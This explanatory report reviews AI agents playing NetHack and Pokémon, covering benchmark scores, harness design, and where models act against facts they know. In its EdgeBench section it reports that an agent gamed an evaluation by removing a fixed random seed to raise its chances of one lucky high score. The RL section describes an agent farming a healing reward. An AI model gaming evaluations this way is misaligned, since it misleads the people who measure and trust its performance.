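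NetHack's own score counts things like gold and killed monsters, so a player can raise it without getting closer to winning. BALROG instead measures progression, from 0 to 100%. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, progression depends on the deepest dungeon level the agent reaches (1 to 50) and its highest experience level (1 to 30), which reflects the character's strength. The percentage is how often human players who got that far went on to win, based on records of their games. If 5 in 100 players who reached a certain point later won, an agent that reaches the same point scores 5%.

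This percentage can overstate the agent's own chance of winning, because people who reach a deep level have usually built up a character that can survive there. An agent that hurries down the stairs with a weak character may get credit for the depth and die a few turns later.

In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with an average progression of 1.57%. That was almost three times the result of the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still close to nothing. Later models have done much better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 6.96% in a harness called BRAID. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report several higher figures, all for the best single game out of several:

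| Model and harness | Best game | Chosen from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox, which has commands for finding paths and exploring | 12.56% | 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra with BALROG's standard harness | 20.61% | 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG, first game only | 25.66% | 10 games |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG, up to five games in a row | 40.8% | 10 series |

An agent's best game is a poor measure of its typical play, because an agent that plays more games has more chances to get lucky. PRO-LONG's lead over GPT-6 Astra in a first game could partly come from having ten attempts instead of five. Even so, the best agents now get far deeper into the dungeon than the models of 2024 did.

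### Right answers and fatal moves

Paglieri and colleagues read the records of the 2024 games and noticed that models often died from mistakes they could have explained. GPT-4o, for example, frequently died after eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when the researchers asked about it directly.

Models also often walked out of the dungeon shortly after starting, which ends the game at once for a player without the Amulet. When Paglieri and colleagues asked them in a separate conversation what happens to a player who leaves, the models correctly answered that the game ends. The researchers wrote a questionnaire on basic NetHack knowledge to further study this gap between what the models know and what they do.

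The third example is overeating, which can choke a NetHack character to death. Some models died this way even though the prompt advised against it at every step. Unlike in the other two examples, the models did not have to recall anything from training.

In *FlashAdventure*, GPT-4o also failed to act on information it had, so the problem isn't limited to NetHack. But a few observed cases aren't enough to tell how often it happens.

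A quiz can also make a model's knowledge look more usable than it is. A question about the danger of rotten food already includes the fact that the food is rotten. During play, NetHack does not label an old corpse as rotten, so the player has to remember when the monster died. A model that sees only 16 observations may no longer have that moment in view. It could know that rotten food is dangerous and still eat the corpse because it does not know the corpse is rotten.

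That explanation is less convincing when the model leaves the dungeon, since it can see which level it is on. But it also has to recognise that the staircase leads up and realise that climbing it will end the game. The same mistake could come from misreading the map, forgetting earlier events, planning badly, or failing to recall a known fact at the right time. Since 2024, researchers have changed the harness in ways that help distinguish these causes.

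### Taking over the small steps

Models may know what to do in NetHack but fail at the small steps, such as walking to a staircase on a map made of text. In BALROG, agents often let monsters corner them during fights in narrow corridors. Adding a picture of the game did not solve the problem. Across BALROG's games, GPT-4o did worse with images than with text alone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same with or without images.

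Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested the effect of having ordinary code carry out these steps. They wrote CodeHack, a library with 78 small Python programs for NetHack, which they call skills. When the model chooses the skill "explore", for example, the program moves the character until it has finished or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health, and then returns control to the model. Other skills fight, pick up armour, open doors or escape from danger.

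Fourteen models played NetHack with single commands only, with skills only, and with both. The rest of the setup stayed the same, apart from the list of actions in the prompt. These are the averages across the models:

| | Single commands | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

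With skills instead of single commands, the models made almost three times as much progress, although they knew no more about NetHack. Skills also made the games cheaper to run, because one decision by the model could cover many steps. The gain in progress was especially large for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, which reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills but only 3% with single commands.

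The dungeon-level figures help explain why knowing the wiki made so little difference. Every game starts on level 1, so an average of 1.19 means that fewer than one game in five got past the first level. Most of the monsters and items the wiki describes matter only later, so an agent that cannot find its way off the first level has little chance to use or misuse this knowledge.

Better memory of the map cannot explain the improvement, because the harness kept a map and an inventory for the agents in all three versions. But CodeHack, like AutoAscend, contains some of its programmers' knowledge of the game, so its skills supply more than movement. Someone who writes an "emergency escape" skill has to decide what a player in danger should do, and the model gets that advice when it chooses the skill.

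The same problem affects the tests on MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack. One kind of task may require the player to cross a river of lava, for example by freezing it with a wand of cold or floating over it with a ring of levitation. In 2024, models failed to come up with such plans. In the CodeHack tests, GPT-5 never solved the hardest task of this kind with single commands, but solved it in 25% of attempts with skills. However, the researchers had added seven skills for crossing lava and levitating. The success shows that GPT-5 could use these skills, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 could have thought of the method itself.

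Single commands remained useful when the library lacked a skill. In one game, a vault guard wanted GPT-5 to drop its gold, and CodeHack had no skill for this. After several useless attempts with other skills, the model dropped the gold with a single command, walked out along the guard's corridor and went back to exploring. Here the model acted on what it understood, but it could have learned what to do from the game's message rather than a wiki, because guards in NetHack tell the player to drop the gold.

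Skills helped a great deal, but average progression was still only 1.98%. Cupiał and colleagues say that the remaining failures involve rare game knowledge, strategic planning, managing supplies over a long game, and fights that need precise control. Some failures may therefore come from gaps in the models' knowledge, even if others come from failing to use what they know.

### Keeping a record of past play

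A NetHack game can last more than 10,000 actions, far more than a model can keep track of from only the last 16 observations. PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built, writes every observation, action and result to a text file. The model can search this file with its own programs to look up events from thousands of steps earlier without reading everything in between.

The researchers compared it with an agent that had the same model and programming tools but no automatic record. This agent could still write notes for itself. Each agent played a series of five games, and PRO-LONG kept its record from one game to the next. The researchers took the best game from each series and averaged these results:

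| Model | Number of series | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The record roughly doubled the result for both models. The comparison is fair because agents with and without the record both had five chances at a good game. But the record made only a modest difference in the first game of a series, when there was no earlier game to learn from. Forgetting earlier events in the same game was therefore probably not the main obstacle for these agents. It may have been a bigger obstacle for the models of 2024, which could not take notes or search a file.

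The improvement in later games has two possible sources. An agent that reads how it died last time may avoid the same mistake. It may also have learned the particular dungeon, because all five games in a series used the same random seed, the number from which the game derives its random choices. Parts of the dungeon could therefore repeat, and the agent could already know where the stairs were. Running the later games with new seeds would show how much of the improvement carries over to an unfamiliar dungeon.

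Kimi K3's results suggest that learning from earlier games can also take time. Its best single game with the record reached 12.6% early in the series and 37.9% in the fourth and fifth games. But that increase comes from the best of 15 series, so one lucky run could account for it.

### Planning and practice

Paglieri and colleagues also blame poor planning. None of their models solved any of MiniHack's Boxoban puzzles, in which pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. In NetHack, o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better than the other models of 2024. The extra reasoning may have helped it apply what it knew, but o1-preview also differed from the other models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

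Practice gives cleaner evidence, because the same model can play before and after it. Cupiał and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, and rewarded them for increases in the game's score. The results for Qwen were:

| | Progression before | Progression after | Deepest level before | Deepest level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 0.29% | 1.94% | 1.17 | 1.54 |
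| Skills | 1.49% | 4.36% | 2.45 | 5.51 |

After practice with skills, this 4-billion-parameter model made more than twice the average progress of the 14 models that used skills without practice. The practice included no new text about NetHack, but it made the model more likely to choose actions that led to a higher score. This fits the idea that the models without practice had useful knowledge but did not act on it.

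This does not prove the idea, since trial and error can also teach a model new facts. A small model may have started with little knowledge of NetHack. The comparison between skills and single commands is also uneven. Each training run covered the same number of decisions, but one decision to use a skill can cover many steps of the game, so the models with skills saw more of NetHack.

In another version, the small models were first trained to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, and then practised in the same way. Qwen's progression rose to 5.25%. Imitation can pass on the larger model's habits, including any that came from text about the game in its training data, much as videos passed on players' habits to Video PreTraining in Minecraft.

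### Writing a program instead of playing

An agent can also put its knowledge into a program, as AutoAscend's developers did. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance, includes one that gives a model 12 hours to write a program that plays NetHack. The program reads the map and the character's statistics and has to survive in several different dungeons. The model can test the program, submit it for a score and improve it as often as the rules allow.

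A model that writes a program to play NetHack can think about food once, write a rule against eating old corpses, and leave the program to apply it on every turn. The model then doesn't have to remember the danger in the middle of a fight, with thousands of other details in view. If the knowing-doing gap comes mainly from failing to recall facts at the right moment, writing a program should make it smaller.

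Scores on the task range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over up to three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 41.9, GPT-5.5 scored 22.5, GLM-5.1 scored 21.6, GPT-5.4 scored 20.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.3. GLM-5.1's result varied too much between runs to rank it reliably against the two GPT models. The scale is unrelated to BALROG's progression measure, so Claude's 41.9 can't be compared with the 40.8% that PRO-LONG reached. Without scores for the same model playing directly on the same scale, we can't tell whether writing a program narrows the gap.

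They also don't show where the rules in the programs came from. Claude may have remembered good strategies from the wiki or found them by watching its early programs die. Comparing each model's first program with its last would help, because the model wrote the first one before getting any feedback.

A high score may also be partly due to luck. While developing the tasks, the researchers found that an agent had removed a fixed random seed from its NetHack program to make its results more variable, which gave it a better chance of one very good evaluation. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 points and its average was 484. The researchers then revised or dropped the tasks with such problems and limited how often agents could submit.

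*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* used EdgeBench's games to test whether models benefit from rewriting their own harness. With the same computing budget, models that revised their harness for each game did 11% better than models that kept a fixed harness and only revised their attempts. This figure is for all the games together, so the benefit for NetHack may have been larger or smaller.

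### Looking things up during play

Ghost in the Minecraft did much better once it had a wiki and recipes. NetHack players keep the wiki open while they play, so it would be natural to let an agent use it too. openSUSE Hack Week's *nethack agent*, a hobby project, aims to give its agent access to the NetHack Wiki and the game's own help. The experiments with CodeHack and PRO-LONG varied the agents' commands and memory, so they don't show how much a wiki would have helped.

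The closest evidence comes from NetPlay, a language-model agent that Jeurissen and colleagues presented in 2024. Like the agents in the CodeHack tests, it chose from ready-made skills, and important events could interrupt a skill. It played best when the researchers gave it detailed information about the situation, and struggled when a task was vague. Giving a model relevant text at the right time can therefore help, even if the model has probably seen much of that text during training.

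The models that died from overeating despite having the warning show the limits of this approach. A general warning at the top of a long prompt may work less well than one that appears just before a meal. An experiment could test this by running the same agent in the same dungeons with no wiki, with a searchable wiki, and with a harness that shows the relevant passage before each risky action. If only the last version prevented deaths, the agent's main problem would be knowing when to look something up. If the agent still died with the passage in view, more text would be unlikely to help. Even a perfect wiki would not include what the ruby potion does in the current game or how long ago the monster on the floor died.

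## Pokémon Red and Blue: full playthroughs by language models

Pokémon Red and Blue are two nearly identical Game Boy games in which the player catches and trains creatures called Pokémon while travelling through a region called Kanto. The player earns a badge by beating each of eight gym leaders. With all eight badges, the player can cross a cave called Victory Road and fight the Elite Four and the Champion. Winning those battles puts the player's team in the Hall of Fame and completes the story.

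Unlike the worlds of Minecraft and NetHack, Kanto has the same caves, items and main events in every playthrough, so a walkthrough can show players exactly where to go next. A model that has memorized one could start the game with the whole route.

Some of this knowledge would be hard to guess. A small tree may block a path until one of the player's Pokémon learns a move called Cut, which the player gets by finding a ship's captain. Other moves let the player cross water (Surf) and push boulders (Strength). A model that remembers all this still has to get to each place and notice the tree.

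### Claude Plays Pokémon

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red. Hershey also published a simple version of the harness. According to Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), this version takes a screenshot, reads data such as money, badges and coordinates from the game's memory, and sends both to Claude. The stream's harness also kept Claude's notes, had a second copy of Claude criticise them, and included a navigation tool that walked the character to a chosen square.

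Even with this help, the model could barely interpret what was on the screen. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that it needed an overlay to interpret the pixel graphics and had to work out its position again after every move. It won three badges in about 35,000 actions, while another public run still had only three after more than 200,000.

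Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes how Claude deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon, a large cave, because it wrongly believed it had got through, when the game had sent it back to a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams. Another promising run ended in a loop because Claude did not realise it had to talk to a character called Bill, a step that any walkthrough includes.

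Models of that time could also recall the plot correctly but misapply it to what they saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all recalled that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of the starting town, but they often mistook an assistant in Oak's laboratory for the professor and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the story from there.

### Gemini Plays Pokémon

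On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started a similar stream with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pokémon Blue. Zhang's harness gave the model much more help. Along with a screenshot, it sent a text map of every square the character had explored, showing how often the character had visited it and what was there, such as water, grass or a tree that the move Cut can remove. Unexplored squares stayed hidden, so the map did not reveal the route.

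Gemini could also call on two more copies of itself. One planned paths through mazes by working through a search algorithm in its reasoning, without running code. The other solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Zhang added this copy after the model had solved two of the four puzzles alone and was making slow progress on the others. Gemini itself wrote most of the instructions for both copies.

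For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played about as well as before. The harness had already turned the important information into text, so Gemini's success is weak evidence that it could read the screen.

Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours and about 106,500 actions. Zhang kept changing the harness during this run. On the project's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang says the only hint these changes included for a particular place was that Gemini had to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the key to a lift.

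A second run, with a fixed harness and no such help, took 406.5 hours and 36,801 actions. It also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different prompt, so the shorter time doesn't show how much the improved harness contributed.

### Guidance Gemini: a walkthrough from memory

Every 25 turns, another copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions. It criticised the main copy's play, pointed out hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true), and wrote a "Walkthrough" with advice on what to do next. According to Zhang's page, this advice came from the model's training data and was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided against it to keep the test fair.

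Ghost in the Minecraft put passages from a wiki into its prompts. Guidance Gemini similarly gave the main copy of Gemini walkthroughs based on what the model remembered about the plot. The main copy might not think about the plot while it was finding a way around a fence, so reading these walkthroughs regularly could help it recall facts at the right moment. A run without the walkthroughs would show how much difference they made.

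A mistake in the walkthrough could spread in the same way. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini often became fixated on false beliefs, and that Guidance Gemini was one of the causes. Once a false belief had entered the model's goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to remove.

### Recall that helped and recall that misled

To progress beyond Cerulean City, the player has to cut down a tree on the east side. In *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), Julian Bradshaw and a friend who followed the streams attribute Gemini's early lead over Claude to Gemini's memory of this exit. But Zhang's harness also labelled these trees for Gemini, whereas Claude had to recognise them on the screen and usually could not. The labels may have helped Gemini as much as its memory did.

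Later Claude models gave more details about the game, including roughly where cave exits are, where to get moves such as Surf, how the plot develops, and that a key is on the fifth floor of Silph Co., an office building. Bradshaw also writes that models seemed to have little or no knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost many hours because it recalled a detail from the games' remakes. In Red and Blue, thirsty guards keep the player out of Saffron City until the player gives one of them a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the player has to bring an item called Tea instead. Tea does not exist in the original games, but Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed some. It searched for the item and even tried to give it to the guard.

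Gemini correctly remembered a fact about the remakes but applied it to the original game. A model can easily make this mistake because the remakes have the same towns and much the same plot as the originals. A newcomer would not have made it, because they would know nothing about the remakes.

Building colours caused a similar mix-up. The streams use modified versions of Red and Blue that add colour, and the roofs in Cerulean City are blue. In later games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. According to Bradshaw's post, every model at first mistook Cerulean's Pokémon Center for a shop. Claude Opus 4.7 did so even though it could read "Poké" on the building. It corrected the mistake after it found the real shop and recalled a screenshot it had saved.

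For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it were completely new to the game and to disregard what it remembered about events, items and where wild Pokémon appear. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini then avoided several mix-ups with other games, but that the instruction may have hurt its play in a few critical places. The instruction could not delete the knowledge, and Guidance Gemini may have brought some of it back, since Zhang's page still described the walkthroughs in June 2025.

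Gemini also misused Full Heal, an item that, despite its name, only cures conditions such as poison and paralysis and does not restore health. In the second run, Gemini needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, partly because it treated Full Heal as a healing item and did not buy proper ones. When someone asked it directly what Full Heal does, it answered correctly.

This is a clearer case of the knowing-doing gap than the rotten food in NetHack, because the player only has to read the item's name, not remember anything from earlier in the game. Gemini had the right fact and could identify when it applied, but did not use it consistently. The misleading name probably contributed, as it confuses human players too.

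In at least one case, no walkthrough could have given Gemini the answer, because Zhang's harness had created the problem. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, the character got stuck on a square whose only exit was to the north. A person can escape by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness pressed them too slowly. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini used Fly, a move that carries the player to any town they have visited. Gemini may well have recalled what Fly does, which is common knowledge among players, but it had to come up with this use of the move by itself.

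### Claude reaches the Hall of Fame

Several newer Claude models got no further in Red than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first real progress past that point in late 2025. It reached Silph Co. after 29,000 steps, then spent just over 50,000 more in the building looking for the Card Key, which opens its doors. The key was on the floor, but Opus 4.5 had come to treat items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the key for a person, although the harness labelled both people and items.

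The model also ignored a set of gold teeth when it collected Surf in the Safari Zone, a park. The teeth's owner gives the player Strength in return for them. Opus 4.5 knew about this trade and had mentioned Strength earlier, but it realised only much later that it needed the teeth. It then used its notes to get back quickly.

Opus 4.5 needed 112,000 steps to find another key in the next dungeon, a mansion with switches that open and close barriers. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026) reports that at 230,000 steps the model had all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road.

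Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps but then got stuck there for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. According to Bradshaw's post, Opus 4.6's vision was too poor to see the switches. A viewer who commented on the post disagreed, writing that the model often noticed that the tile looked different but dismissed it as an item or decoration. The model once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

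Opus 4.7 finally finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it was better at noticing when an approach wasn't working. Hershey had also changed the harness, adding tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and letting the model press more buttons in one step. But Hershey had removed some hints about the graphics and the second copy of Claude that gave criticism.

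Luck may also have helped Opus 4.7, which had thrown away the item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier Claude models often used Dig to escape from caves when they got confused, and leaving reset the puzzles they had solved.

Recalled knowledge can explain only part of this progress. A model can recall from the plot that it has to cross Victory Road, but the obstacles that delayed Claude longest required it to recognise a small tile, keep track of switches or rely on the right note. A more detailed memory might have helped with the Card Key, if the model had also recognised the key.

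### Fable 5 plays FireRed from screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, without a map, navigation tools or data from the game's memory. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost.

Hu tried to repeat the result in July with a new harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, the harness sent Fable 5 one screenshot and the model's own notes, which started empty. The model could press buttons or rewrite its notes. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the record of recent play. The game kept running while the model generated its response. Hu's only copy of FireRed was a Chinese fan translation, so Fable 5 also had to read low-resolution Chinese text.

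Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The run ended at 2,000 turns, shortly after the model set out for Mt. Moon. Hu estimates that finishing the game at this pace would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars. The replication covers one of eight badges and leaves out the caves and puzzles that delayed earlier models the longest, but it supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 can play without maps or memory data.

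Fable 5's instructions were not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games and to trust only the screen and its notes. But at turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the model wrote a plan for the next part of the story. It predicted that its rival would choose Charmander and start a battle. It then planned to walk to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak. The rival chose Charmander on the next turn, and the parcel first appeared in the game at turn 219.

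### What a reasoning log can show

The mention of the parcel is strong evidence of recall because nobody could guess its name and the harness offered no other way to learn it. It would be weaker evidence if the harness had read the game's memory or given the model written tips. It also matters that the plan was in the notes, because Hu saw only summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, while the notes are the exact text that the model wrote and later read.

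The log does not show how much the knowledge helped. The only road out of the starting town leads to Viridian City, and the shop clerk there hands over the parcel, so a player who had never heard of it would probably also have got it soon. Recall would save much more time where the next step is far away or hard to guess. An experimenter could measure the saving by changing the errand and seeing how much longer the same model took.

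A model can also be wrong about what it seems to remember. In another passage, Fable 5 identified an opponent as a boy from Route 3 who is famous among players for talking about his shorts, and it tried to recall his team. Hu dates this passage to turn 1,725 and takes it as further evidence of recall. But the game normally keeps players off Route 3 until they have the first badge, which Fable 5 won around turn 1,785. Either the turn number is wrong or Fable 5 misidentified its opponent, so the passage shows that the model knew about the boy but doesn't establish that it was facing him.

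The screen showed Chinese names, but Fable 5 wrote "Viridian" 304 times and "Brock", the first gym leader's English name, 153 times. It must have learned in training which English names match the Chinese ones. This doesn't prove that it knew what happens next in the game, because a model can translate a name it has just read without knowing that.

An agent may use a fact without recording it in the log, for example by walking straight to the right door without writing down why. An agent can also seem to learn something during play that it already knew. Early on, Fable 5 walked into a ledge, tried several places along it, found a gap and noted that players can cross ledges only downwards. Guides explain this rule, so the model may have known it and failed to recognise the ledge.

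Hu also ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which is set in another region. The model knew which town to go to and understood how ledges work, but in 763 turns, with several restarts, it never found its way past the first route. Hu concludes that the model played FireRed more fluently because it remembered that game in more detail, and rules out vision as the explanation because the same model played both games.

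The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. Crystal is an older game with coarser graphics, so the same model may find it harder to see the gaps in a ledge. The first route also has a different layout, and many guides describe Crystal too. GPT-5.1 had finished the game in 108 hours with a harness that supplied a map. Fable 5 may have failed because it remembered the general plot but not the exact path, or because that one route is difficult. For a better test, Hu used Team Rocket Edition, a recent fan-made game, in *The Brave Wanderer*.

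Hu saw the opposite problem with a smaller model from Alibaba. While playing Crystal, it misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where Red and Blue begin. Like Gemini with the Tea, it seems to have applied its memory of one game to another.

### Jev and its coach

Downing reported on 27 September 2026 that Jev, the system that plays by picking from a list of choices, had reached the Hall of Fame in Pokémon Red in under a week, according to its developer. Claude models had been stuck in the same game for months, but they had to decide which buttons to press.

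Jev is not a language model and presumably had not memorized a walkthrough, but its coach, Claude Opus 5, very likely had. Earlier Claude models could already recall the plot of Red well. If Opus 5 told Jev where to go next, its advice served the same purpose as Guidance Gemini's walkthroughs. The result is therefore weak evidence that a system can finish Red without recalled knowledge. To find out how far Jev gets by itself, its developer would have to run it without the coach, even at dead ends.

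### Comparing models across harnesses

OpenAI's models have the lowest published counts for a finished game. These figures come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

| Model | Game | Furthest point | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Three badges | About 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished | About 106,500 actions |
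| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 36,801 actions |
| o3 | Red | Finished | 18,184 steps |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 steps |
| Fable 5, Hu's run | FireRed | One badge at the count given | 1,785 turns |

These numbers measure different things. GPT-5's steps are probably decisions by the model, each of which can include several button presses, though TechRadar treats them as steps the character walks. In Hu's run, Fable 5 pressed an average of 3.3 buttons per decision. Opus 4.7 needed fewer steps than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, but a commenter on Bradshaw's post suspects that it needed more button presses.

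The amount of help the models received also varied. Hu examined nine well-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found only one that shows the model nothing but screenshots. That harness has no memory, so it stops after 100 turns. Some of the others read coordinates from the game's memory even though their developers say the model sees only the screen.

Removing parts of a harness shows how much a model still needs them. Gemini has since finished Blue without the map, the data on which squares it can walk on, or the ready-made copies for paths and boulders. It did so about two months before Claude finished Red. Bradshaw considers this harness comparable to Claude's, but Gemini could still write its own programs to find paths. Karten and colleagues record that Gemini had already finished Crystal and Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, with earlier versions of the harness.

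A fairer comparison uses the same harness for every model. In one informal test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 played Red with almost identical harnesses, and Gemini had no clear lead over Claude. Much of the gap between the Claude and Gemini streams in 2025 therefore probably came from their different harnesses. A few short runs aren't enough to confirm this, though, because the time a model takes to get through the same cave may vary widely from run to run.

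Zhang also ran the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Pro reached the early milestones much faster. Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths. Since the harness gave both models the same map, this suggests weaker reasoning. But Flash may also have less knowledge of the game, and comparing the models' times can't separate the two effects.

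## Pokémon agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can start Pokémon Red already knowing the plot, but an agent with no prior knowledge has to find each step of the story by chance, and random play gets almost nowhere. In a forum discussion of one project that trains such an agent, *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025), a participant reports testing random button presses for billions of steps without leaving the first town. Developers therefore use reward shaping, which requires them to know the steps already.

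The programmer Peter Whidden made this approach famous with a 2023 video that has more than 7.5 million views. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden's agent beat the first gym leader, but after 50,000 hours of simulated play it still could not get through Mt. Moon, the cave before the second gym. It also kept buying Magikarp, a notoriously weak Pokémon. Whidden later joined a group of researchers who studied a similar agent more systematically.

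### Seven buttons and four rewards

In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on roughly the first fifth of the game. In this part, the player beats the first two gym leaders, Brock and Misty, and helps a character called Bill near Cerulean City.

Before each decision, the agent received small greyscale images of the current screen and the two before it, a map of the squares it had visited, the health and level of each of its Pokémon, and a list of the story events it had completed. It did not receive the species or moves of its Pokémon. It then pressed one of seven buttons. One part of its neural network processed the images and another processed the numbers. A shared layer combined the results and produced a probability for each button and an estimate of future reward.

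The agent learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO lets the agent play for a while, then works out whether each action turned out better or worse than the network had estimated. This difference is the action's advantage, *A*. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the average of

min(q·A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

Here *q* is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps *q* between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the policy had a 10% chance of pressing a button, and pressing it turned out well. Raising the chance to 12% increases the formula's value, but raising it further does not, so a single lucky batch of play is less likely to change the policy drastically. The researchers ran 32 copies of the game at once and updated the policy after every 65,536 button presses. One training run took about 36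 hours.

The agent earned rewards for four things:

- **Events:** 2 points for beating a trainer or completing a step of a quest.
- **Exploration:** 0.005 points for each new square.
- **Healing:** 2.5 points for restoring one Pokémon from no health to full health, and proportionally less for smaller amounts.
- **Levels:** 0.5 points per level until the party's levels add up to 22, then 0.125 points per level.

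Pleines and colleagues compared several versions of the agent with 30 playthroughs by skilled people. These are the shares of games that reached each milestone, taken from the point in training where each version did best:

| Milestone | People | Standard agent | Without level reward | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Brock | 100% | 99% | 95% | 76% |
| Reach Cerulean City | 100% | 85% | 79% | 49% |
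| Beat Misty | 100% | 27% | 31% | 21% |
| Finish Bill's quest | 100% | 11% | 32% | 48% |
| Finish Cerulean City | 100% | 0% | 3% | 21% |

The standard agent beat Brock about as quickly as the human players did, but took more than twice as many button presses to reach Cerulean City (25,299 against 11,188). Results varied widely among the five training runs for each version, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

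Bill's quest consists of three interactions in a fixed order, and leaving the house resets them. The version with memory, which carried information forward from earlier steps, finished the quest almost every time it visited the house. A version without memory, which played with faster text and no battle animations, visited the house in 71% of games but finished the quest in 19%.

No version of the agent reached the third gym, because a tree blocks the way. The agent would have had to get the move Cut, teach it to a suitable Pokémon and select it from a menu while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. Language models recall the whole sequence from guides, but the reinforcement-learning agent had to find it by trial and error, with no reward until the last step.

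### Rewards that led the agent astray

The agent sometimes found ways to earn points without progressing. With Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, it learned to fight wild Zubats in Mt. Moon almost endlessly. Bulbasaur and the Zubat kept draining health from each other, and the agent earned points each time Bulbasaur recovered. The agent healed about 399 times per game, compared with 23 for people, and never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, it got there in 26% of games.

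But removing rewards could also hurt performance. Without points for healing, the standard agent almost never visited Pokémon Centers, so when its whole team fainted, the game sent it back to the first town instead of a nearby Center. Without points for exploration, it visited only 35 squares on average and reached no milestones. When exploration was worth ten times as much, the agent beat Brock in only 4% of games.

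The agent also had trouble connecting an early choice with its later consequences. When it could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander because Charmander was one or two button presses closer than the others. Choosing any of them earned an immediate reward, while the battle with Brock, against whom Charmander is weak, was more than 3,000 steps away. The agent multiplied future rewards by 0.997 per step, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft, so a point from beating Brock was worth about a ten-thousandth of a point at the time of the choice. Someone who has read that Brock uses rock-type Pokémon can choose well without tracing a defeat back to the first choice.

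### How far the agent learned from scratch

The network began with random behaviour and learned from its own play, without any text or demonstrations. In that sense, it learned from scratch. But Pleines and colleagues had already put some of what people know about Pokémon into the rewards and the setup:

| Design choice | Human knowledge it contains |
|---|---|
| Start after the delivery of Oak's Parcel | This errand involves backtracking, which is hard to learn |
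| Start with Squirtle | Water-type Pokémon do well against Brock |
| Points for events | Which trainers, conversations and quests count as progress |
| Points for new squares | The story requires exploration |
| Points for healing | A healthy team gets further |
| Smaller reward above a combined level of 22 | That level is reasonable for fighting Misty |
| Map of visited squares and list of completed events | Which parts of the past are worth remembering |
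| 2,048 extra steps after each event | An agent that is making progress deserves more time |

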